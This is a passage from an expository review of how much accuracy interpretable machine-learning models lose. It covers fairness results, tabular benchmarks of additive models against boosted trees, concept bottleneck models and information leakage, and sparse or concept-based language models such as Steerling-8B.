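A classifier that labels points "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside it illustrates all three. If a decision tree approximating this classifier may split only on horizontal position, it must give the same label to a point inside the circle and one directly above it. If the tree may split along any straight line, it can reach any accuracy, but the depth it needs can grow without limit as the inputs concentrate near the edge of the circle. If no inputs fall in a narrow ring just outside the circle, the tree's splits can form a polygon within the ring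 and classify every input correctly.

A tree of the fixed depth may still be too deep for a reader to follow. When the ring's width is 10% of the circle's radius, a polygon with eight sides fits, so a tree that checks one side at a time has a depth of eight. When the width is 1%, the polygon needs 23 sides. The general proof produces much deeper trees. It starts from trees of depth d that do slightly better than guessing on every population, then takes a majority vote among a fixed number of them and writes the vote as one tree. With 25 trees of depth three, the final tree could have a depth of up to 75.

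In the fixed-depth case, the theorem guarantees that there is some depth limit at which the tree is almost as accurate as the black box. It gives no guarantee for a user whose limit is lower. Bressan and colleagues leave open how much data and computation it takes to find the tree, so their result concerns only the approximation error.

### Why a simple classifier can always be improved

A theorem about fairness seems to contradict the argument from many good models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that for every simple prediction function there is a more complex one that is strictly more efficient and strictly more equitable. Agarwal proves a similar result in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, with a different measure of fairness and a weaker assumption about the disadvantaged group.

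Suppose a bank ranks loan applicants by the probability that they will repay, and approves a fixed share of them. Applicants with identical features form a *cell*. A classifier is "simple", in the sense used here, if it merges cells with different repayment rates and treats everyone in the merged cell alike. Shallow trees do this, and so does dropping a feature. Linear classifiers don't necessarily merge cells, and Agarwal notes that the theorem does not cover them.

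The proof improves a merged cell by separating out a few of its best applicants. Suppose the cell combines 50 applicants with a repayment rate of 80% and 50 with a rate of 40%, and half of each group are disadvantaged. If the bank approves 30 at random, on average 18 repay and 15 are disadvantaged. If it instead approves ten randomly chosen disadvantaged applicants from the 80% group first, then picks 20 at random from the other 90, on average 19.6 repay and 18.9 are disadvantaged.

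This is consistent with the argument from many good models, because a strict improvement can be tiny. A tree that is 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the best one can be improved, but it is well within the usual tolerances. The theorem also assumes that the bank knows each cell's true repayment rate, so it addresses only approximation error. With little data, the estimates for many small cells may be so poor that merging the cells lowers the test error. The improved rule also has drawbacks. It uses group membership, which the law may forbid, and it treats applicants with identical features differently by chance.

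Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that simplification creates an incentive to use group membership that did not exist before. Suppose that only ten of the 50 applicants in the 80% group are disadvantaged, compared with 40 of the 50 in the 40% group. Within each group, disadvantaged applicants repay as often as everyone else, so a bank that sees all the features learns nothing more from knowing who is disadvantaged. Once the two groups are merged, disadvantaged applicants have an average repayment rate of 48%, compared with 72% for the others. A bank using the simpler model can then predict repayment more accurately by counting disadvantaged status against applicants.

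## The measured cost on tabular data

Most measurements of the accuracy lost to interpretability come from *tabular data*, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. On such data, the best interpretable models are usually almost as accurate as the best black boxes and sometimes more accurate. The losses are clearest on large datasets. However, most studies compare one kind of model with another without setting a limit on complexity, so they don't measure how much a limit of five leaves or five features would reduce accuracy.

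### Additive models and boosted trees

The interpretable models that do best in recent comparisons are generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

For a quantity such as a price, the score is the prediction, and for a yes/no question, a fixed formula turns the score into a probability. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains that GAMs are more accurate than simple linear models because their curves can take any shape. A reader can plot the curve for age and see how much age adds to the score at 40 or at 80, whatever the values of the other features.

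A plain GAM can't represent an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the earlier example, where the label is 1 exactly when two yes/no features agree, no sum of two curves gets more than three of the four combinations right, so a GAM reaches at most 75% accuracy if the combinations are equally common. Many modern GAMs therefore add a few terms for pairs of features, and a reader can view each term as a heat map.

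*Gradient-boosted trees* are the usual black box for tabular data. The algorithm adds up hundreds of small trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular implementations. Each tree may combine several features, so nobody can read the total. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a GAM that also boosts trees, but each tree may use only one feature or one chosen pair. All the trees for age, for example, add up to a single stepped curve. Comparing an EBM with XGBoost therefore comes close to measuring how much accuracy is lost to the additive restriction.

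### Early evidence

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared rules that use a single feature with the pruned trees of the C4 program on 16 datasets then in common use. On almost all the datasets, the one-feature rules were only about three percentage points less accurate. This is one of the few studies to set a definite limit on model complexity, and the limit is very strict. Elomaa (1994) replied in *In Defense of C4.5* that a gap of a few points still matters, and questioned whether Holte's datasets were representative. Both objections also apply to much of the later work.

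In medicine, the standard interpretable model is *logistic regression*, a linear formula for a probability. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

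In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC, measured on the logit scale, was zero. In the other 137, machine learning scored 0.34 higher on that scale, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. Most of the apparent advantage of machine learning thus came from comparisons with methodological weaknesses, such as flawed validation.

The review is weaker evidence about black boxes than its title suggests. It counted single classification trees as machine learning, and these are interpretable if they are small. The 95% interval around the zero difference also runs from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale, so if logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the average for machine learning could be from about 0.71 to 0.78.

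### Twelve datasets in detail

In *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) tested five additive models, two traditional interpretable models and four black boxes on 12 public datasets, mostly with default settings. They report results for each dataset, which shows where the cost arises. The table compares EBM with XGBoost, with datasets ordered by number of cases. For yes/no tasks it gives the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags (higher is better). For tasks that predict a quantity it gives the *RMSE*, the square root of the mean squared error (lower is better). A positive cost means that XGBoost did better.

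| Task | Cases | Measure | EBM | XGBoost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 205 | RMSE | 0.083 | 0.097 | −0.014 |
| Student grades | 649 | RMSE | 0.730 | 0.800 | −0.070 |
| Violent crime | 1,994 | RMSE | 0.311 | 0.343 | −0.032 |
| Water safety | 3,276 | F1 | 0.631 | 0.642 | 0.011 |
| Stroke | 5,110 | F1 | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.003 |
| Customers leaving | 7,043 | F1 | 0.797 | 0.782 | −0.015 |
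| Loan repayment | 10,459 | F1 | 0.725 | 0.710 | −0.015 |
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | RMSE | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| House values | 20,640 | RMSE | 0.181 | 0.163 | 0.018 |
| Income over $50,000 | 32,561 | F1 | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.002 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | F1 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.004 |
| Airline satisfaction | 103,904 | F1 | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.018 |

XGBoost performs best on all five datasets with more than 11,000 cases, and EBM on five of the seven smaller ones, as one would expect if a restriction helps when data are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful. The evidence is stronger for some datasets than for others. On the student grades, the RMSE had a standard deviation of about 0.14 across test sets, so a difference of 0.070 could easily be chance. On the bike rentals, the standard deviation was about 0.001, so the loss of 0.019 is real.

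Zschech and colleagues compare the best additive model with the best black-box model on each dataset and find that the largest differences are 0.012 in F1 and 0.019 in RMSE. They call these differences marginal and conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Whether 0.019 is marginal depends on the scale. On the bike rentals, a gap of 0.019 means EBM's RMSE is 46% higher than XGBoost's and its mean squared error is more than twice as high. On house values, EBM's RMSE is 11% higher. Averages can also hide such losses. Across the seven yes/no tasks, EBM trails XGBoost by an average of only 0.001 in F1 because its gains on two tasks offset its loss on the airline data.

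The figure of 0.012 also depends on what counts as interpretable. On the airline data, the best additive model was ExNN, with an F1 of 0.951. ExNN mixes many features into each of its curves, and Zschech and colleagues find the result hardly interpretable when there are many features. If EBM replaces ExNN, the gap to XGBoost grows to 0.018.

Some ties between models are uninformative. In the stroke data, only 249 of the 5,110 patients had a stroke, so a rule that predicts "no stroke" for everyone gets an F1 of 0.928, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. Seven of the 11 models in the study scored exactly 0.928. If complicated models barely improve on a constant prediction on some dataset, choosing an interpretable model will show almost no loss of accuracy there, however the models compare on other data.

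The measured cost also depends on which black box is used for comparison. On the student grades, EBM beat XGBoost by 0.070 but lost by 0.018 to a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many trees grown on random variations of the data.

### Twenty datasets with careful tuning

Default settings can make either kind of model look inaccurate. In the 12-dataset study, neural additive models, which learn each curve with a small neural network, overfitted so badly that their RMSE on the bike rentals was 1.214, compared with 0.499 for linear regression. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger study by much of the same team, searched thoroughly for good settings and compared seven GAMs with seven common models on 20 datasets. Its 68,500 runs average about 245 for each model on each dataset.

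The seven common models were linear or logistic regression, decision trees and five black boxes (random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two kinds of neural network). The GAMs' accuracy was competitive with the black boxes', and Kruschel and colleagues again conclude that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data.

A strict trade-off would mean that a more interpretable model is always less accurate, so a few datasets on which a GAM is more accurate than a black box are enough to refute it. A GAM can still be substantially less accurate on a particular dataset, such as the bike rentals. But the result does undermine the practice of choosing a black box without first trying a GAM, which rests on the misconception the study was meant to correct.

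The choice of datasets further limits the conclusion. For the 12-dataset study, Zschech and colleagues chose medium-sized public datasets on organisational and social problems and excluded physical and biological ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy on datasets dominated by interactions among many features, so a collection with few such datasets will make GAMs look better than a collection with many.

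### Additive models against neural networks

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews published studies instead of choosing its own datasets. It covers 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on real tabular data, with 430 datasets in total. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM better on 19%, and the two equivalent on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were mainly interested in a third model.

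Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported figures. For each dataset they calculated the logarithm of the ratio of the GAM's error to the network's, then fitted a statistical model that allowed for year, field, dataset size and network size. They found no consistent advantage for either type of model. In studies that reported the AUC, networks did slightly better on large datasets and GAMs on small ones, but neither difference was statistically significant in recent years.

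This is a lack of evidence for a difference, which is weaker than evidence that the difference is small. The baseline in the RMSE model is a 2011 engineering or computing study with few cases, few features and a small network. For that baseline, the estimate is 0.11 on the log scale (standard error 0.28), which means the GAM's error is about 12% higher than the network's, with a 95% interval from 36% lower to 93% higher.

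About three-quarters of the unexplained variation in the RMSE comparisons, and 97% in the AUC comparisons, was between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper. The results apparently depended more on who ran the comparison, and how, than on which of their datasets they used. Most papers described tuning in too little detail for anyone to find out why.

The networks in the review were also small. Where papers reported the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had only one. The median number of parameters beyond the input layer was 21 among networks described in enough detail to count them. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven features. A tie with such a small network on so little data is weak evidence of how a GAM would compare with a well-tuned black box on 100,000 cases, especially since boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data.

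### Interpretable models against one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for binary classification. It shows how much the choice of interpretable form affects accuracy, but not how much accuracy users lose by choosing interpretable models over black boxes, because it tested no black boxes.

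EBM ranked first at predicting quantities. The next best were *symbolic regression*, a GAM called IGANN, and a lasso with squared, cubed and multiplied features. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. Plain linear models did worst overall. They fell behind when the relationship was far from linear, but all the methods performed about equally when one feature correlated strongly with the answer.

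The methods had no stable ranking on yes/no tasks, except that EBM had a slight lead and *naive Bayes*, a simple method that treats the features as independent within each class, did poorly. Billa and colleagues tried to predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would win, but their predictions for yes/no tasks were mostly useless. They advise training several models and comparing them.

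Symbolic regression did relatively well on small datasets and worse on large ones. The 300-second time limit does not seem to be the cause, because tripling it on ten of the larger datasets made a negligible difference. The chosen formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, so Billa and colleagues suspect that the method's preference for short formulas was too strong. A penalty on length that does no harm with a few hundred cases can thus reduce accuracy with many thousands.

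Two comparisons, each within one model family, come closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model. The lasso used fewer features than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. GOSDT, the optimal-tree algorithm described earlier, produced much smaller trees than the standard greedy method and was only slightly less accurate. Its main drawback was training time, which was about 100 times as long. Billa and colleagues use "interpretability tax" to mean this extra training time, not a loss of accuracy.

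Even here, nobody fixed the tree size in advance. The hyperparameter search could choose any GOSDT weight from 0.01 to 0.2 per leaf. By the ceiling worked out earlier, a weight of 0.01 allows up to 51 leaves and a weight of 0.2 allows at most three. The search chose the weight that gave the best predictions, so the results don't show how much accuracy a user who needs at most five leaves would lose.

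Tuning also changed the ranking of the methods. IGANN's developers had reported that it could outperform EBM, but they had set EBM's number of pairwise interactions to zero. When Billa and colleagues allowed up to two, EBM outperformed IGANN.

### Stronger black boxes

The accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes widens whenever someone invents a better black box, even if the interpretable models stay the same. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a GAM with a term for every pair of features and tested it on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables. It ranked in the top third for both regression, against 29 other methods, and classification, against 32. They describe its performance as comparable to that of leading methods, including XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and several recent neural networks.

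Ranks don't show how much methods differ in accuracy. If ten methods have accuracies from 90.0% to 90.9% in steps of 0.1 points, the worst is 0.9 points behind the best. If their accuracies run from 50% to 95% in steps of five points, even the second-best is five points behind. A place in the top third is good evidence that a GAM can compete, but a hospital still needs to know how many extra errors to expect.

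*Tabular foundation models* are newer competitors: neural networks pretrained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given the labelled rows of a new table, they predict the unlabelled ones without further training. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reports that its model, TabPFN, outperformed tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Additive models also look best against boosted trees at these sizes. On the loan data above, EBM leads XGBoost by 0.015 in F1. If a foundation model beat XGBoost by 0.03 there, EBM would trail it by 0.015.

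Neither the 12-dataset study nor the 20-dataset study included a foundation model, so they may understate the accuracy gap between interpretable models and the best predictor now available. Foundation models might also help narrow that gap. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which interactions a GAM should include. The final model is still additive, and its users don't need the black-box foundation model.

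An ordinary test set can also overstate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model, if the model will be used on cases unlike those in its training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues took 40 datasets and cut a connected region out of the middle of each, using a search for regions where models would do badly. They trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. Their GAM's performance dropped significantly less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006), perhaps because smooth curves bridge a gap better than stepped trees. The test is artificial and involves one black box, but it gives some reason to measure the accuracy loss on the kind of data the model will be used on.

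### An additive model with a hundred features

On the violent crime data, which have 99 features, EBM's RMSE was 0.311, lower than that of any black box in the 12-dataset study (the best scored 0.319). By the usual comparison of errors, interpretability did not reduce accuracy here. However, the model can have 99 curves, plus the ten pairwise terms that Zschech and colleagues allowed. Reading all 109 plots at one minute each would take almost two hours.

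A GAM with a term for every pair of features is far larger. With p features it has p curves and p(p − 1)/2 pairwise terms, which makes 55 plots for ten features and 4,950 for 99. Reading all 4,950 at one minute each would take more than 80 hours. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their model did worse without pairwise terms, so at least some of its accuracy depends on terms that few people would look at.

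Whether such a model is interpretable depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Billa and colleagues distinguish models that a person can work through as a whole from models whose parts a person can inspect separately, and put GAMs in the second group. An auditor who only wants to know how age affects a model's predictions can look at one curve and ignore the other 98, so a limit on the total number of curves would be pointless. But a clinician who has to calculate a score by hand can't use 99 curves and needs such a limit. EBM offers no direct control over how many features it keeps, and the 12-dataset study doesn't show how the error changes when EBM is limited to ten features.

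Separate inspection can also mislead, because different algorithms for fitting GAMs can learn different things from the same data and sometimes give contradictory explanations (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*). On the income data, EBM gave several features almost equal importance, while another GAM, GAMI-Net, relied mostly on one. Their F1 scores were 0.866 and 0.856 respectively. Each set of curves describes its own model correctly, but neither necessarily describes how income depends on the features.

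### Measuring understanding as well as accuracy

The comparisons above assume that a GAM is easier to understand than a boosted ensemble. Kruschel and colleagues scored their models on six properties, including additivity, sparsity and smoothness, without asking users. Billa and colleagues object that these criteria give counter-intuitive results, such as a low score for decision trees.

Bell and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured accuracy and interpretability in two public-policy settings. They tested whether participants could predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well participants felt they understood it. The black boxes could be as understandable to participants as the interpretable models, and they found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding. One explanation they offer is that extra information about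 a model can confuse people, as eight visible coefficients seemed to do in the apartment experiments.

The result means that a table comparing GAMs with XGBoost measures only the accuracy lost by using a GAM. Whether users understand the GAM better needs a separate test. The result doesn't show that black boxes are as good as interpretable models for every purpose, because someone who can guess a model's usual output may still be unable to check an unusual decision or find a mistake in the data.

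### The figures side by side

The table combines these results with two from earlier sections. Unless otherwise noted, a positive difference means the more interpretable model performed worse.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Budget | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holte | 16 datasets | one-feature rules and pruned trees | one feature | about 3 points of accuracy on almost all |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 71 clinical studies | logistic regression and machine learning | none | no average difference in AUC where the risk of bias was low |
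| Zschech and colleagues | 12 datasets | EBM and XGBoost | none | −0.015 to 0.018 in F1, −0.070 to 0.019 in RMSE |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 20 datasets | seven GAMs and seven common models | none | GAMs competitive with the black boxes |
| Doohan and colleagues | 430 datasets | GAMs and neural networks | none | 12% higher RMSE at the baseline, with an interval from −36% to 93% |
| Billa and colleagues | 216 datasets | 16 interpretable methods | tree depth of at most 6 | no black box to compare with |
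| Dimitriadis and colleagues | 300 datasets | a GAM with all pairs and about 30 other methods | none | rank in the top third |
| Boner and colleagues | 8 datasets on reoffending and credit | small trees and black boxes | 4 to 10 leaves | none, on datasets listed for this reason |
| Schwartz and colleagues | spam detection | predict-or-defer trees at different coverages | minimum coverage | 9.7 points of accuracy between 30.5% and 75.5% coverage |

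Only the last row shows how the error changes with the budget. About two-thirds of the accuracy loss in that row came in the second half of the increase in coverage, so each extra unit of interpretability reduced accuracy more than twice as much there as in the first half.

Comparing two families of model at one level of complexity each doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall as a model is simplified. If a GAM with 20 curves matches XGBoost, the same GAM limited to five curves might lose half a point of accuracy or ten. The lasso and GOSDT results suggest that people can often simplify a model a good deal before accuracy suffers, and Holte's rules suggest that even one feature is sometimes enough to predict fairly well. But a user with a fixed limit on complexity can't tell from these results how much accuracy they will lose on a new dataset. To find out, the user has to train the best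 model at several limits, train a strong black box on the same data, and compare their errors on held-out data.

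## The measured cost on images and text

People can follow a tree that splits on a patient's age because they know what age means, but the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself, and neither do most of the values a language model computes from a sentence. Counting features or leaves is therefore a poor measure of whether people can follow image and text models. Designers usually limit a layer of named concepts inside a network, or the number of connections in it, instead. The measured losses in accuracy are often small, but some understate the real loss because information can get around the limit.

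### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* makes a prediction in two stages. A network g scores the input x on concepts that people have named, such as "black bill", and a second model f predicts the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts.

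Users can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. On the x-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The interpretability loss is the *concept loss*, which measures how far the scores are from the true concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two stages:

- *Joint* training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. This is the penalised form. At λ = 0 it gives an ordinary black box.
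- *Sequential* training first finds the g with the lowest concept loss, then fits f to its scores. This amounts to a constraint with the tightest possible budget, since the labels cannot influence g at all.
- *Independent* training fits f to the true concepts, although f will receive predicted ones in use. The constraint then covers f too, which cannot adapt to the mistakes of g.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the joint objective as a linear scalarisation, or weighted sum of several losses. The objective therefore shares the weaknesses of the penalised form, including a weight that is hard to interpret. Koh and colleagues picked the weight with the highest label accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. This weight applies to each concept separately, so the total across concepts was 10 for the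 x-rays and 1.12 for the birds. When they tried 0.01 on the x-rays, the concept scores matched their named concepts so poorly that replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
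| Network with concepts as extra outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the birds, the joint bottleneck is 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two bottlenecks are 6.5 and 6.8 points less accurate. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it learns from the same concept labels but does not have to predict the species from them. The bottlenecks are 3.7, 7.8 and 8.1 points less accurate than that network.

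On the x-rays, the joint bottleneck beats the ordinary network by 0.023. The network with extra outputs gains 0.016 without a bottleneck, so most of the improvement probably comes from the additional labels. The x-ray task also suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade.

A concept bottleneck can also be more accurate than an ordinary network when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one type of place in training and shuffling the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. They caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily reduce errors when backgrounds change.

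### Leakage

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a network scores "black wings" at 0.7 for crows and 0.9 for ravens. Both scores mean that the bird has black wings, but the second stage can still tell the species apart with a cut-off at 0.8. A reader who sees only "black wings" given as the reason cannot tell how it did so.

This is *leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

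I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the concepts as yes-or-no values, ĉ the scores and H the conditional entropy. In the example, knowing that the wings are black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. The concept loss is a poor guide to it, because a score can agree well with its name and still contain something else.

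Leakage makes the cost of interpretability look too small, since the accuracy no longer comes from the named concepts alone. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives a clear case, an artificial yes/no task with three concepts:

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 60% |
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concept scores | 95.9% |
| Original features, without concepts | 99.3% |

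The bottleneck appears to cost 3.4 points. A model that used only what the concepts mean would lose 24.8.

That model was trained sequentially, so its concept network had never seen the labels. The scores carried the extra information because they varied with the input. Joint training also rewards the concept network for encoding that information in the scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which tested one concept at a time, a joint model made far fewer errors than a second stage given the true concept. Sequential and independent models did about as well as that second stage. Separate training can therefore limit leakage, but the earlier sequential model shows that it does not rule it out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to concepts that do not fully determine the label, as is usual in practice.

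The common remedy is to round each score to yes or no, which gives *hard* concepts instead of *soft* ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Accuracy was still high with soft concepts but fell to about 0.5 with hard ones, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

However, some of the accuracy lost in this way is real. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training on hard concepts lowers performance because the two stages cannot communicate during training. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), hard concepts can also leak information, through concepts that are irrelevant to the label. Eight irrelevant yes/no concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species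 its own code.

### A tree on top of bird concepts

The second stage of a bottleneck model is often a neural network, which people cannot interpret even if every concept is clear. Schwartz and colleagues replaced it with a predict-or-defer tree, using the same bird photographs and 112 concepts. Their baseline was a soft bottleneck whose second stage had 200 hidden units between the concepts and the 200 species, and therefore 112 × 200 + 200 × 200 = 62,400 connection weights.

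They fine-tuned one image network to predict the concepts and another, with 22.2 million parameters, to predict the species directly from the pixels. They then grew a CART tree on hard concepts and used the second network's prediction at some of its leaves. The tree had a depth of eight, which allows 256 leaves. A depth of seven would allow only 128, too few for 200 species. With 4,794 training photographs, a full tree would average about 19 per leaf.

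With a budget of 43% of inputs deferred to the image network (57% coverage) and at most eight checks on any path, the combined system matched the accuracy of the soft bottleneck. The tree correctly identified the bird in one photograph as a Green Kingfisher. A second kingfisher shared the features tested in the first four checks, such as a black bill, but had a grey back. After two more checks, the tree deferred to the image network, which correctly identified a Belted Kingfisher.

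The zero applies to all the photographs together, so the tree may be less accurate than the baseline on the ones it explains. For example, if the baseline were right on 80% of all the photographs and the image network were right on 85% of the deferred ones, the tree would need to be right on only 76% of the rest to match it. The baseline is also a bottleneck model, and Schwartz and colleagues note that these tend to be less accurate than an unconstrained network, so a model that matches the baseline may still be less accurate than an unconstrained network.

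The explanation also starts at the concepts, which a network with millions of parameters has estimated from the pixels. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a path "can be wrong about the bird even when its answer is right". The concept error in Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks averaged about 3.4%. If errors were independent and equally common for all concepts, about a quarter of eight-step paths would include at least one mistake. A reader can catch some of these by comparing the path with the photograph, but the tree does not show why the network mistook a green back for a grey one. So for 57% of the photographs, people get a full account of how the concepts lead to a species, but no account of how the network estimated those concepts.

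### Text with readable features

For some text tasks, word frequencies are readable enough to use directly. The spam data in Schwartz and colleagues' experiments describe each e-mail by 57 numbers, mostly word frequencies. The black box, a set of gradient-boosted trees, classified 94.7% of held-out e-mails correctly. The predict-or-defer trees described earlier were 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the black box at 30.5% coverage and 10.8 points less accurate at 75.5%.

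Much of this loss may come from how the data were prepared. As with the banknotes, the trees could use only whether each number was above or below its median. In a separate experiment with the exact numbers and more careful tuning, accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was between 94% and 95%, compared with about 87% before. The tuned trees may also have been larger, so the two results may not reflect the same limit on complexity.

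### Language models with few connections

A language model has no comparable list of features. It predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The next token in the text serves as the label, so this training needs no human labelling. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used the constrained form in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limiting the number of nonzero weights. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. The limit tightened during training, and the sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

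A low count alone does not make a network readable, so Gao and colleagues measured interpretability separately. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that could do the task to a fixed standard while everything else was held at its average value.

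The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on the training task. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One part detects the opening mark and its type, and a later part copies the type to the end of the string.

When the loss is held equal, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a network of fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights also raises the loss.

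Gao and colleagues have better evidence than circuit size that they understand parts of their model. One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long lists. But they studied only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

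### Language models with named concepts

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that concept bottlenecks often reduce accuracy because a fixed set of concepts omits information the task needs. Hybrid designs recover this information through an additional channel that has no named concepts.

The largest such model in the recent literature is Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it to fill in masked tokens, and again the text supplies the answers. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the network's internal state into three parts:

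state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The output scores are linear in this state, so one can calculate exactly how much each part contributes. There are more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. Over a trillion tokens were too many to label by hand, so a separate model assigned the named concepts to passages of text. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words associated with a concept. Machine-made names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

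Training combines both formulations. The objective has several weighted penalties, including those for wrong concepts and for overlap between the named and unnamed parts. In the later stages, a hard limit allows at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts to contribute at each position.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, with scores from 48.2% to 67.3%. The 6.2-point gap does not isolate the accuracy lost to interpretability, because the other models were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training choices alone can make this much difference. An extra round of training, which corrected a poor masking schedule and added mathematics and code, raised Steerling-8B's average by about 10 points on a slightly different set of tests. After further supervised training on example instructions and answers,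 it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

The budget is also looser than the word "concept" suggests. The two concept parts account for 87.6% of the output by Madsen and colleagues' measure, but this includes the unnamed concepts, which learn whatever the named ones leave out. Removing the residual would have raised the figure to 100% by definition, but they kept it because performance dropped too much without it.

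*The Standard Interpretable Model* goes further and argues that the trade-off is an artefact of model design. It reports language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, though its design, as described earlier, also has a residual. Such results are good evidence that developers can add an interpretable part to a capable model with little loss of accuracy. They do not show how capable that part is on its own, which researchers can test by switching off the residual and, in Steerling-8B, the unnamed concepts as well.

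### Whether the cost grows with model size

To find out how the cost changes with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation. They fitted the lowest loss at each amount of computation, C, with a curve proportional to C^α:

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
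| Fills in masked tokens | −0.053 | −0.072 |

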